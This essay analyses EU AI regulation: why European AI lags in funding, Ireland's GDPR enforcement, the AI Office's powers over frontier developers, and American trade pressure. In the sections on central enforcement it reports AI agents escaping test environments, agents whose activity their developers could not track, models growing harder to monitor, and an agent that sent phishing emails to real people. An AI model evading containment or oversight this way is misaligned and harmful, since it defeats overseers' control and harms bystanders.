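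Capital markets probably explain more of the gap in start-up funding than regulation does. Jia and colleagues count 137 American venture funds larger than $1 billion since 2013, and 11 in the EU. One reason is that pension funds, major investors in American venture capital, are much smaller in most of Europe. Draghi put pension assets at 32% of GDP in the EU and 142% in the United States. He also reported that close to 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Nearly all of this period came before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

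National laws make it harder for a European company to grow even before it needs that capital. A start-up that expands from Spain to Germany faces different company, tax, insolvency and employment law. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers inside the EU act like a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. Those figures are probably too high, because the method counts differences in language and taste as barriers. In a 2024 paper, the economists Yann Coatanlem and Oliver Coste stress the cost of dismissing staff, which makes it expensive to abandon a risky project that fails. Repealing the AI Act would not remove any of these obstacles, and common rules that replace national ones may reduce them.

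Energy matters mainly for data centres. Draghi found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, so a price difference of $80 per megawatt-hour costs its owner about $70 million a year. If the building and its chips cost $4 billion and last five years, that is $800 million a year, and the more expensive electricity adds about 9%. This is a disadvantage, but a developer racing to release its next model may care more about the extra year and a half that Draghi says a data centre takes to build in Germany.

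The AI Act can explain little of the shortfall in data centres, because its main duties for models depend on where a developer sells them, not where it trains them. The United Kingdom is a rough comparison for start-ups. It kept data protection law close to the GDPR and never adopted the AI Act, yet in 2024 it attracted about a third as much private AI investment as the United States, relative to the size of each economy. This suggests that avoiding the AI Act is not enough to close the gap with the United States, though Britain differs from the EU in many other ways.

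### Measuring the effect of the AI Act

The methods economists used to study the GDPR would work poorly on the AI Act. The Act has no single starting date, since its duties apply in stages. Governments also negotiated it during the investment boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A comparison of European and American AI funding since then would mostly measure how much a few Californian companies had raised. A better design would compare European start-ups whose products fall into the high-risk category with similar start-ups whose products don't, before and after investors learned which products the category covered.

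Surveys are a poor substitute for data on what firms did. In 2022 the German organisation appliedAI and its partners asked 113 European AI start-ups about the draft AI Act. Half expected it to slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% said they were considering giving up AI or moving outside the EU. These answers were expectations and possible plans, based on a draft that later changed, and the companies had an interest in lighter rules.

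### From small data firms to model developers

Many of the costs in the GDPR studies fell on small companies, because much of the compliance work is the same for firms of any size. In a survey that Johnson cites, 74% of small and medium-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000 on compliance. For a company with $1 million in annual revenue, $100,000 is 10% of revenue. For the frontier developer in the earlier example, compliance costs only 0.4% of revenue. A cost that small is unlikely to decide whether investors fund the company or where it builds.

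The AI Act's computing threshold also spares small developers the heaviest duties, so the Act might avoid the GDPR's tendency to strengthen the largest firms. But it could still favour them for two reasons. Business customers may prefer a supplier with a large legal department, as websites preferred Google under the GDPR. And investors in a European start-up that hopes to train a frontier model have to expect the full duties to apply while the company is still far smaller than its American rivals.

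The effects of uncertainty are more likely to extend to large developers than the effects of cost. INFORMS lists uncertainty about what counted as compliance among the likely reasons investors held back in 2018, and similar uncertainty kept some of the largest companies' models out of Europe for months. Precise guidance would reduce this problem without weakening the rule.

Small companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, most resemble the firms in the GDPR studies. James Bessen and colleagues surveyed AI start-ups about the GDPR in 2020 and found that it had led them to create new positions, move resources and delete data. The AI Act's high-risk rules could impose similar burdens from December 2027, which would be noticeable for a start-up with twenty employees. But those rules have little to do with the catastrophic risks that the duties for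 frontier models address.

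## Competition between member states inside the union

Common rules stop member states from competing through weaker laws, but governments can still compete through weaker enforcement, as Davies and Vadlamannati's findings on labour standards suggest. The incentive to enforce weakly is greatest when one state supervises a company on behalf of the others, because that state gets most of the jobs and tax revenue while people in every state bear the harm.

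Ireland, for example, has about 1.2% of the EU's population. If a breach by a company in Dublin costs Europeans €100 million, spread evenly, people in Ireland bear €1.2 million of it. Leniency that brought Ireland investment worth €5 million would leave the country better off, but the union as a whole would lose at least €95 million.

### How the one-stop-shop works

The GDPR gives host states this role through its "one-stop-shop", which lets a company operating in several member states deal mainly with one data protection authority.

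1. The company's main establishment determines its lead authority. This is usually the place of its central administration in the EU, or the place where it makes decisions about personal data.
2. People can complain to the authority in their own country, which passes the complaint to the lead authority.
3. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.
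4. If they object, the lead authority either amends the draft or refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit.
5. The Board settles the dispute by vote, and the lead authority must issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

The Board can therefore correct a lenient draft, but it normally has to wait for the lead authority to write one. In exceptional cases, an authority can use an urgency procedure, as Norway's did in 2023 to restrict Meta's targeted advertising. The Board then had Ireland extend the ban across Europe.

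A company can choose its lead authority by choosing where to put its European headquarters. Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft all have theirs in Ireland, as The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023) notes. Low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce would probably have attracted them anyway.

### Ireland's record

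Ireland's authority had received 2,189 cross-border complaints by the end of 2025, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It was the lead authority for 1,927 and had concluded 1,519 of those. It also had 53 cross-border inquiries open. Its fines since May 2018 came to €4.04 billion, but in 2025 it collected only €125,000, all from a public education board in Dublin. An Irish court has to confirm each fine before the authority can collect it, and large companies usually appeal.

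Major cases have taken between about three and more than seven years.

| Case | Started | Decision | Fine | Effect of the Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information for users | December 2018 | August 2021 | €225 million | Raised the fine from a proposed €30–50 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the US | August 2020 | May 2023 | €1.2 billion | Required a fine where Ireland had proposed none |
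| Meta, security of user tokens | September 2018 | December 2024 | €251 million | None |
| TikTok, data transfers to China | September 2021 | April 2025 | €530 million | None |
| Meta, a user's request for data | 2018 | Preliminary draft only, October 2025 | – | – |

A final decision may not end the case either. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) allows companies to challenge the Board's binding decisions directly. WhatsApp's case therefore went back to a lower court more than seven years after the inquiry began.

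The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, calls Ireland the bottleneck of European enforcement. ICCL's *2023 DPA report* (2023) calculated that the Board had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in EU-wide cases, excluding complaints resolved amicably. Only one other country had ever been overruled, in a single case, according to ICCL's *Statement on remarks by Data Protection Commissioner on RTE Six One News* (2023). The 75% is based on so few decisions that leaving out three raises it to 88%. It also includes decisions that the Board changed only in part. In the case about Meta's transfers to the United States, Ireland had already proposed to make Meta suspend them, and only four of the 47 authorities consulted objected to the lack of a fine. Ireland argued that adding a fine would be disproportionate.

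ICCL also criticised Ireland for closing 83% of cross-border complaints through amicable resolution. The share was similar in 2025, at 78% (163 of the 208 complaints Ireland concluded). The Data Protection Commission says amicable resolution is often best for the person who complained, for example when the dispute began with a misunderstanding. It is a reasonable outcome for someone who only wants a copy of their data, but it may leave the company free to treat other users the same way.

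Ireland's more recent record is better. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* states that the Board issued no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025 and interprets this as growing consensus. Other authorities might simply have stopped objecting, but the size of the TikTok fine suggests that Ireland has become stricter.

A national authority can impose large fines when it doesn't have to wait for Ireland, as France did in 2025. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* reports that France issued 84 fines worth €486 million that year, while Ireland issued four worth nearly €531 million. Almost all of the French total came from two fines for breaking rules on cookies, €325 million for Google and €150 million for the Irish subsidiary of the retailer Shein. The one-stop-shop does not cover those rules, so France could act against both companies itself.

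This doesn't prove that Ireland was lenient in order to attract investment. Limited resources could also explain it. In 2025 its data protection authority had 295 staff and a budget of €29 million to supervise many of the world's largest internet companies, which can afford long legal battles. But the Irish government sets that budget, and it has a lot of tax revenue at stake. Ireland collected about €28 billion in company tax in 2024, excluding the money it recovered from Apple. All the data protection fines since 2018 would amount to about a seventh of that, if the courts uphold them.

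### Deadlines for the lead authority

The EU has responded by setting deadlines in the European Parliament and Council's regulation *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). The lead authority must send the other authorities a summary of the main issues within three months of confirming that it is responsible, and they normally have four weeks to comment. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of a complaint-based investigation, the Board decides. This should prevent a lead authority from narrowing a case before the others can object.

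The lead authority has 15 months to produce a draft decision and can extend the deadline once, by up to 12 months, in complex cases. Ireland took about two years to produce its drafts in the WhatsApp case and the case about Meta's data transfers to the United States, so both would have needed an extension. A late decision remains valid, but if the lead authority misses the extended deadline, another authority that has warned of a need to act can take provisional measures in its own country.

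The law does not change how the lead authority is chosen, and according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, it covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027. Even this modest change drew an objection from Sweden's parliament, which argued that the proposal breached the principle of subsidiarity (European Parliament, 2025). That principle reserves for the member states whatever they can do well enough themselves.

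### Apple's tax rulings

Ireland's tax treatment of Apple is the clearest case of a member state competing for a digital company. In 1991 and 2007, Ireland's tax authority approved Apple's method for dividing the profits of two subsidiaries registered in Ireland. Apple attributed most of the profits to "head offices" that had no staff or premises and were not resident in any country for tax purposes. The Commission calculated that one of the subsidiaries, Apple Sales International, paid an effective rate of 1% on its European profits in 2003 and 0.005% in 2014, compared with Ireland's normal rate of 12.5%.

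EU law on state aid prohibits governments from favouring particular companies in ways that distort competition in the internal market. In August 2016 the Commission found that Ireland had favoured Apple in this way and ordered it to recover up to €13 billion (about €2,700 per Irish resident) from the company, plus interest. Ireland nevertheless denied giving Apple special treatment, and both appealed. The EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decision in 2020, but the Court of Justice reversed that judgment in September 2024 and upheld the decision in a final ruling.

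The case shows that a government may turn down a very large sum to protect its appeal to foreign companies, and that the union can overrule it. But the Commission took ten years to win after opening its formal investigation, and it lost similar cases about Fiat and Amazon in Luxembourg. State-aid law also applies only to selective advantages, so Ireland could legally offer every company a 12.5% rate.

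The law on state aid is even less useful against weak enforcement of safety rules, because it covers only advantages that the state funds, for instance by giving up tax. A regulator that puts off investigating an AI system usually gives up no revenue. The Commission would instead have to sue the member state for failing to apply the AI Act, and prove a pattern of neglect. Delay also matters more for safety, because a court cannot undo an attack that a dangerous model made possible, whereas Ireland could recover the tax with interest a decade later.

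### The dispute over foundation models

Governments with domestic AI developers also tried to soften the AI Act itself. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed adding rules for foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models, and by October negotiators were discussing stricter duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties.

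France had Mistral AI, a start-up founded that spring, whose advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which announced more than $500 million in funding that month. Italy had no developer of similar prominence, so the interests of national companies don't fully explain the alliance.

The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish "model cards" describing what their models could do and where they failed. The codes would carry no penalties at first, though the EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the codes. The governments argued that the risk lies in how people use a model, so the law should regulate applications. Their opponents replied that a small company building on someone else's model can't test or repair it as well as the developer can.

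France, Germany and Italy lacked the votes to block the law on their own, and negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023 that kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added heavier ones for those with systemic risk. The compromise kept codes as a way to demonstrate compliance, and the model cards the three had proposed resemble the documentation that the Act now requires. Open-source developers received exemptions. The computing threshold for systemic risk was high enough that probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini exceeded it at the time. President Macron criticised the deal within days, but all 27 governments endorsed it in February 2024.

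The outcome was closer to the Parliament's position than to the three governments'. The governments were concerned that Europe would fall behind the United States. They were not trying to take investment from their neighbours, since their proposal would have applied across the EU and to American developers too. Because the law was shared, they had a reason to weaken the rule for everyone instead of only at home.

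### Central enforcement for the largest companies

A bloc can prevent uneven national enforcement by policing the largest companies itself instead of leaving them to national authorities. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the extra duties of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months, as Christoph recounts. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, about two years after opening the case. That is faster than any of the Irish decisions in the table, though the cases differ too much for a strict comparison.

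The AI Act takes the same approach to providers of general-purpose models. Christoph points out that having the Commission impose the fines avoids the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR enforcement. National governments can still lobby the Commission on behalf of developers based in their countries.

According to Mondaq, the AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest platforms and search engines under the DSA. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office therefore supervises a frontier developer's chatbot built on its own model, while national authorities supervise a start-up's recruitment tool that uses the same model.

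| Task under the AI Act | Who does it | Can a company choose a lenient one? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising general-purpose models and their providers' own systems | Commission, through the AI Office | No |
| Supervising most other AI systems | National authorities, each in its own market | Hardly |
| Certifying some high-risk systems | Certification bodies approved by national authorities | Yes, from any member state |
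| Running most regulatory sandboxes | National authorities | To some extent |

### What national authorities still do

National authorities will enforce the Act's bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, and most of its rules for high-risk systems once these apply. They work under product safety law, which has no lead authority. If the French authority finds that a recruitment tool from an Irish company is unsafe, it can restrict the tool in France and notify the other authorities. Unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified and the other states must take appropriate measures too. If there is an objection, the Commission decides. A lenient authority in the company's home state therefore can't protect it elsewhere, as long as another authority has the staff to investigate.

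Some member states may not have enforcement authorities with enough money and staff. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the deadline. Italy named two agencies in a law that September, and Ireland divided the work among 15 existing bodies, but Germany still had no law in place at the end of the year. There appears to be no reliable count of how many of the 27 governments have given their authorities adequate resources. Ireland's data protection authority, one of the 15 bodies, received about 4% more funding in 2025, while its new cases rose by 45%.

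Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. Where the Act requires outside certification, mainly for some biometric systems, the provider can usually choose a certification body from any member state. These bodies compete for fees from the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient. National authorities must monitor them and can withdraw a body's approval to certify.

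### Choosing a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The idea came from British financial regulation, and the AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that different national approaches could lead to "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies look for the most favourable one. Governments have a reason to compete, because an early and attractive sandbox may bring in AI start-ups. Research has found that financial sandboxes tend to coincide with more venture investment.

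The main legal benefit of a sandbox is protection from fines under the AI Act for companies that take part in good faith. When the tests end, the company receives a report that authorities and certification bodies throughout the EU must consider favourably. A lenient sandbox in one member state could therefore help a company that sells its product in much stricter ones.

Ahern also explains why the benefits of sandboxes are limited. The AI Act doesn't let national authorities relax other laws in a sandbox, and the final report does not create a legal presumption that the product complies. Luxembourg plans to offer companies an "assurance of compliance" but leaves certification to the bodies responsible for it. An authority can stop the tests if it finds a significant risk that the company can't adequately reduce. Companies may decide not to join, since they have to share confidential information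 and still go through the normal assessment afterwards.

National sandboxes also matter little for the risks from frontier models, because they mainly serve companies preparing high-risk systems for sale. Putting a recruitment tool through a lenient sandbox does not exempt the underlying model, whose provider the Commission still supervises.

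## The first months of central enforcement

Only the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, so no national authority can step in if the Commission is slow or short of staff. By December 2026, four months after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission had used only the mildest of them.

### How the powers escalate

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to provide technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers, according to Mondaq. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can issue a new request, and the company risks a fine if it still doesn't answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

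If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of the model. The Office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. It can appoint panel members to run the tests. It can demand access to the model through an API, which lets software send queries to the model, or through other technical means, including access to the source code.

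Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its obligations, mitigate a systemic risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It can order mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so its power to order changes depends partly on the Office's ability to test models.

Before ordering anything, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. A developer might, for example, commit to running its cybersecurity tests only on machines with no connection to the internet. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

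Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The maximum is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with revenue of €50 million could be fined 30% of its annual revenue. For Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion. Mondaq gives the same 3% maximum for withholding information or access, which matches the wording of Article 101 in the 2024 law, but Christoph gives 1%.

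### When a foreign firm refuses

The Commission can't send inspectors into an office in San Francisco, but it can fine a company for refusing an evaluation without first proving that the model is dangerous. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

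A refusal is also easy to detect, so the outcome depends on whether the Commission is willing to impose the sanction. For the developer in the earlier example, the maximum fine of $1.5 billion is far more than it costs to answer questions or give testers access.

The Commission would then have to collect the money. National courts in the EU enforce its fines against property in their territory, but American courts generally do not enforce foreign penalties. Collecting from a company with European subsidiaries and paying customers would therefore be much easier than collecting from one that publishes open weights from abroad and sells nothing in Europe, which would have very few assets in the EU to seize.

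The Commission has not yet had to test this. In November, Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that all the companies asked about safety in August had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

### Bargaining over Mythos

Before August 2026, the Commission couldn't fine a company for withholding access to a model, so it had to negotiate. The Next Web reports that the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyberattack capabilities, for months before the company agreed in June.

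Anthropic agreed within about two months of the date when refusal would have become punishable. The Commission's approaching powers may have strengthened its position, but The Next Web does not explain why Anthropic agreed. The company had also signed the Code of Practice, which commits it to outside evaluation, and it had an interest in good relations with its future supervisor. A wait of several months seriously handicaps a regulator when developers replace their leading models several times a year.

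### From the first requests to planned proceedings

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Wright gives the same date. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported them on the 26th. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about enforcement that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* mentions.

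Some of the requests were about safety. The Office asked advanced developers how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not asked every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

Other requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content or had not responded to informal approaches. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients of the August requests were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

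Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The documents he saw were titled "Simple request for information", but he thinks they show that the Office now expects providers to have their paperwork ready. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests and said several Chinese companies had also received binding ones, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The two American companies had volunteered documents about the summer's escapes, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews.

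On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were involved, and how the companies had changed their practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Three days later, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still had incomplete information and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is a harder problem than late reporting, because a company can't report what it doesn't know.

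Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. Bloomberg's sources date the questions about the incidents to October, not November. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not be a finding that either company had broken the law.

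### What the AI Office can check for itself

Most of what the AI Office knows about a frontier model comes from its developer. In July the Commission announced 38 more people for the Office, AP reported. The Commission had put the Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but many of them promote AI research and industry or work on other parts of the Act.

Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for strict enforcement, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. That figure can't be compared directly with the 125. The 38 newcomers also may not all work on frontier models, since the AI Omnibus gave the Office many AI systems to supervise as well. Pour Demain's number is a judgement about what the job requires, and the workload will depend on how often the Office tests models instead of reading reports about them.

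The Office can buy some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to provide technical help with AI safety. One part of the tender covers the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Scientific Panel, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, can have up to 60 members, but they are outside experts with other jobs.

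Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but it can't compel a developer to do anything. Even so, it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in late July 2026. According to Wright, the institute tested the OpenAI model with the model's cyber-misuse filters switched off, which normally requires the developer's cooperation.

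Developers have reason to cooperate with the institute because its staff can find flaws that their own teams missed. But they could stop cooperating whenever it became inconvenient, whereas a developer that refuses the AI Office risks a fine. The Office still needs people who can make good use of the access it compels developers to give.

It also needs somewhere safe to run the tests. The Commission says it is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on providers' statements alone, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The British institute's experience suggests this will be difficult. Its security team noticed the agents' unsanctioned activity from internet traffic leaving the network and contained it within about an hour, but by then an agent had sent phishing emails to real people.

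False or incomplete answers are a greater threat to enforcement than open refusals, because they are much harder to detect. Suppose a developer could save $200 million by neglecting its safety tests and telling the AI Office that they were thorough. With a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, honesty is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is above

200 / 1,500 ≈ 13%.

If the Office only reads what developers send, the chance may well be lower. Whistleblowers can raise it, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for them. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the Office under Article 89, though they see only how the model behaves in their own products.

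In November, Pour Demain, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results.

The AI Office could verify an evaluation by repeating a sample of the tests on the same version of the model. To verify how much computing went into training, it would need records from the developer or its cloud supplier, because testing the finished model can't show this. It would also need internal records to learn how staff used a model before release, and the dispute over the Act's scope makes those records harder to demand.

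### The pace of the Digital Services Act

The Commission's case against X under the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some idea of how long a case under the AI Act might take. The table compares the two laws step by step.

| Step | DSA, case against X | AI Act, OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement could begin | August 2023 | August 2026 |
| First formal requests | October 2023 | August 2026, to providers generally |
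| Formal proceedings | December 2023 | Planned for December 2026 or January 2027 |
| Preliminary findings | July 2024 | – |
| Fine | December 2025 | – |

The AI Office sent its first requests faster than the DSA team did, but its planned proceedings would come at roughly the same pace as the DSA's. If the next stages also took as long as they did under the DSA, a fine would follow around the end of 2028. By then, the developers would probably have replaced the models involved several times.

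The comparison could be too optimistic. Christoph points out that the DSA team had more staff and could draw on years of experience with competition cases. The Commission must also establish that the AI Act covers tests at all, whereas nobody doubted that the DSA applied to a public social network. But OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted that the break-ins happened, so the Commission has fewer facts to prove.

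### Dialogue or penalties first

Commitments can produce results much sooner than fines. In April 2024 the Commission opened DSA proceedings against TikTok over a version of its app that rewarded users for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok offered to withdraw them from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August, 105 days after opening the case. But the rewards were a small and recent part of TikTok's business. A frontier developer would give up more by delaying a model or changing how it trains one.

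Christoph argues that early structured dialogues could show that the AI Act works without years of litigation, provided they lead to specific commitments. If they produce only vague assurances, he expects developers to conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation. The Commission's uncertain legal position is another reason to negotiate. If it fined OpenAI over a test and lost in court, every developer would learn that such tests are exempt. A binding commitment could make testing safer without a court ruling, but the next developer could still dispute the Act's scope.

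The signatories of the open letter want the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Events in 2026 partly support their position, since months of informal contact preceded access to Mythos and the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient. But formal proceedings can still lead to a negotiated outcome. TikTok made its offer only after the Commission had opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards, and OpenAI or Anthropic could also offer commitments after proceedings begin.

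## Trade threats from outside and calls for delay from within

If the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act, the American government might respond with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over fines under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA). European companies and governments have also pressed for the AI Act to be delayed, and in 2026 they obtained a delay to its rules for high-risk AI systems.

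### American threats against European digital law

In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries that taxed, fined or regulated American technology companies in ways he considered unfair. In July, he and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed to cap American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. In a joint statement that August, the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large internet companies pay telecom operators for traffic. It did not promise to change the DMA or the DSA.

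| Date | American pressure | EU response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Letter opposing the AI Act's Code of Practice | Held: published the Code in July |
| April 2025 | Objections to DMA fines on Apple (€500 million) and Meta (€200 million) | Held |
| August 2025 | Threat of tariffs and limits on chip exports over digital rules | Delayed a €2.95 billion competition fine on Google by a few days, then imposed it |
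| November 2025 | Offer of lower steel tariffs in return for softer digital rules | Held: fined X €120 million under the DSA 11 days later |
| December 2025 | Visa bans on five Europeans | Held |
| July 2026 | Threat of "substantial" tariffs after DMA fines of €890 million on Google | Held, with talks on compliance continuing in October |

The clearest sign of trade policy affecting a fine came in 2025, when one was delayed by a few days after the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly objected to its timing.

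The visa bans followed the fine on X, which Trump called censorship. Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* reports that the five people banned included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. X appealed in February 2026 but also began to comply, and in July the Commission accepted its plan for giving researchers more data. In September the US Justice Department asked the EU's General Court to let it support X's appeal. Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* quotes a Commission spokesperson as replying that the EU had "a lot of evidence" and would defend the fine.

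### The fine on Google

The EU carried out its side of the Turnberry agreement in June 2026. The Parliament approved it by 440 votes to 151 (Stan, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, 2026), and the Council then adopted the two regulations needed (EUbusiness, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*, 2026). American industrial goods have entered the EU duty-free since July (inSüdthüringen, *Zollkonflikt*). The Commission continued enforcement in the meantime, ordering Meta on 9 June to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp (Mayer Brown, *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?*, 2026).

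On 23 July the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restrictions on app developers. The search decision, *Case DMA.100193* (European Commission, 2026), covers Google's comparison tools for shopping, flights, trains and hotels, among other services. Two days earlier, American lawmakers had asked Trump to investigate the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026).

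On 24 July Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which lets Washington impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers discriminatory. He predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed", according to The Journal's *Trump threatens EU with 'substantial' tariffs in retaliation for fines*. Mason's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* notes that a new investigation would take months, although Trump could revive an old one into digital taxes. The new investigation had apparently not begun by late November, when the Townhall column *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging him to open it formally.

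Google complied within the Commission's 60-day deadline, changing its European search results on 8 September. It called the change the largest reduction in quality in its history and said that users outside the EU would see no difference, according to Khaleej Times' *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* (2026). The rule therefore had no Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide.

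In mid-October the Commission was still discussing with Google whether the changes were enough, according to Späthling, in *EU macht Ernst*. If they weren't, it could impose further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. An EU official had put the original fines at 0.22% of Google's turnover, which implies annual turnover of about €405 billion and a maximum penalty of

5% × €405 billion / 365 ≈ €55 million a day.

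After 17 days, these payments would exceed the original fines. The Commission has kept its fines low relative to the DMA's maximum of 10% of turnover. That may reflect fear of American retaliation, but a regulator could also reasonably start with modest fines under a new law.

The United States has also used tariffs on goods as leverage. In October, Penfrat (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, quoted a POLITICO report that Washington would not lower tariffs on steel and other goods unless the EU softened DMA enforcement. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed a tariff of up to 15% on EU goods because of excess manufacturing capacity. The rate could rise to 20% if talks or existing commitments proved unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Frankl (2026) reports in *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* that the Commission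 insists on the 15% cap.

This proposal shows how much pressure tariffs could add, although it does not concern digital rules. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. Raising tariffs by five percentage points on all of those goods would add about €27 billion a year, 30 times the fines on Google. The real sum would be smaller because of exemptions and lost trade, and American importers would pay some of it.

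Threats can weaken a law even if the EU never changes it. The condition for compliance given earlier, p × S > C, assumed that the regulator punishes every breach it detects. If it does so only with probability q, the condition becomes

p × q × S > C.

If the developer in the earlier example believes trade pressure will prevent half of all fines, the effect is the same as halving the chance of detection, and the expected fine falls to about the cost of the cheapest way to comply.

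### Carbon charges on foreign flights

The EU did change a law under foreign pressure in 2012. From January of that year, airlines needed a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted on flights to or from EU airports. A flight from San Francisco to Paris needed permits for the whole route, most of it outside European airspace. American airlines had challenged the law, but the Court of Justice upheld it in December 2011, reasoning that the law applied only to aircraft that used European airports.

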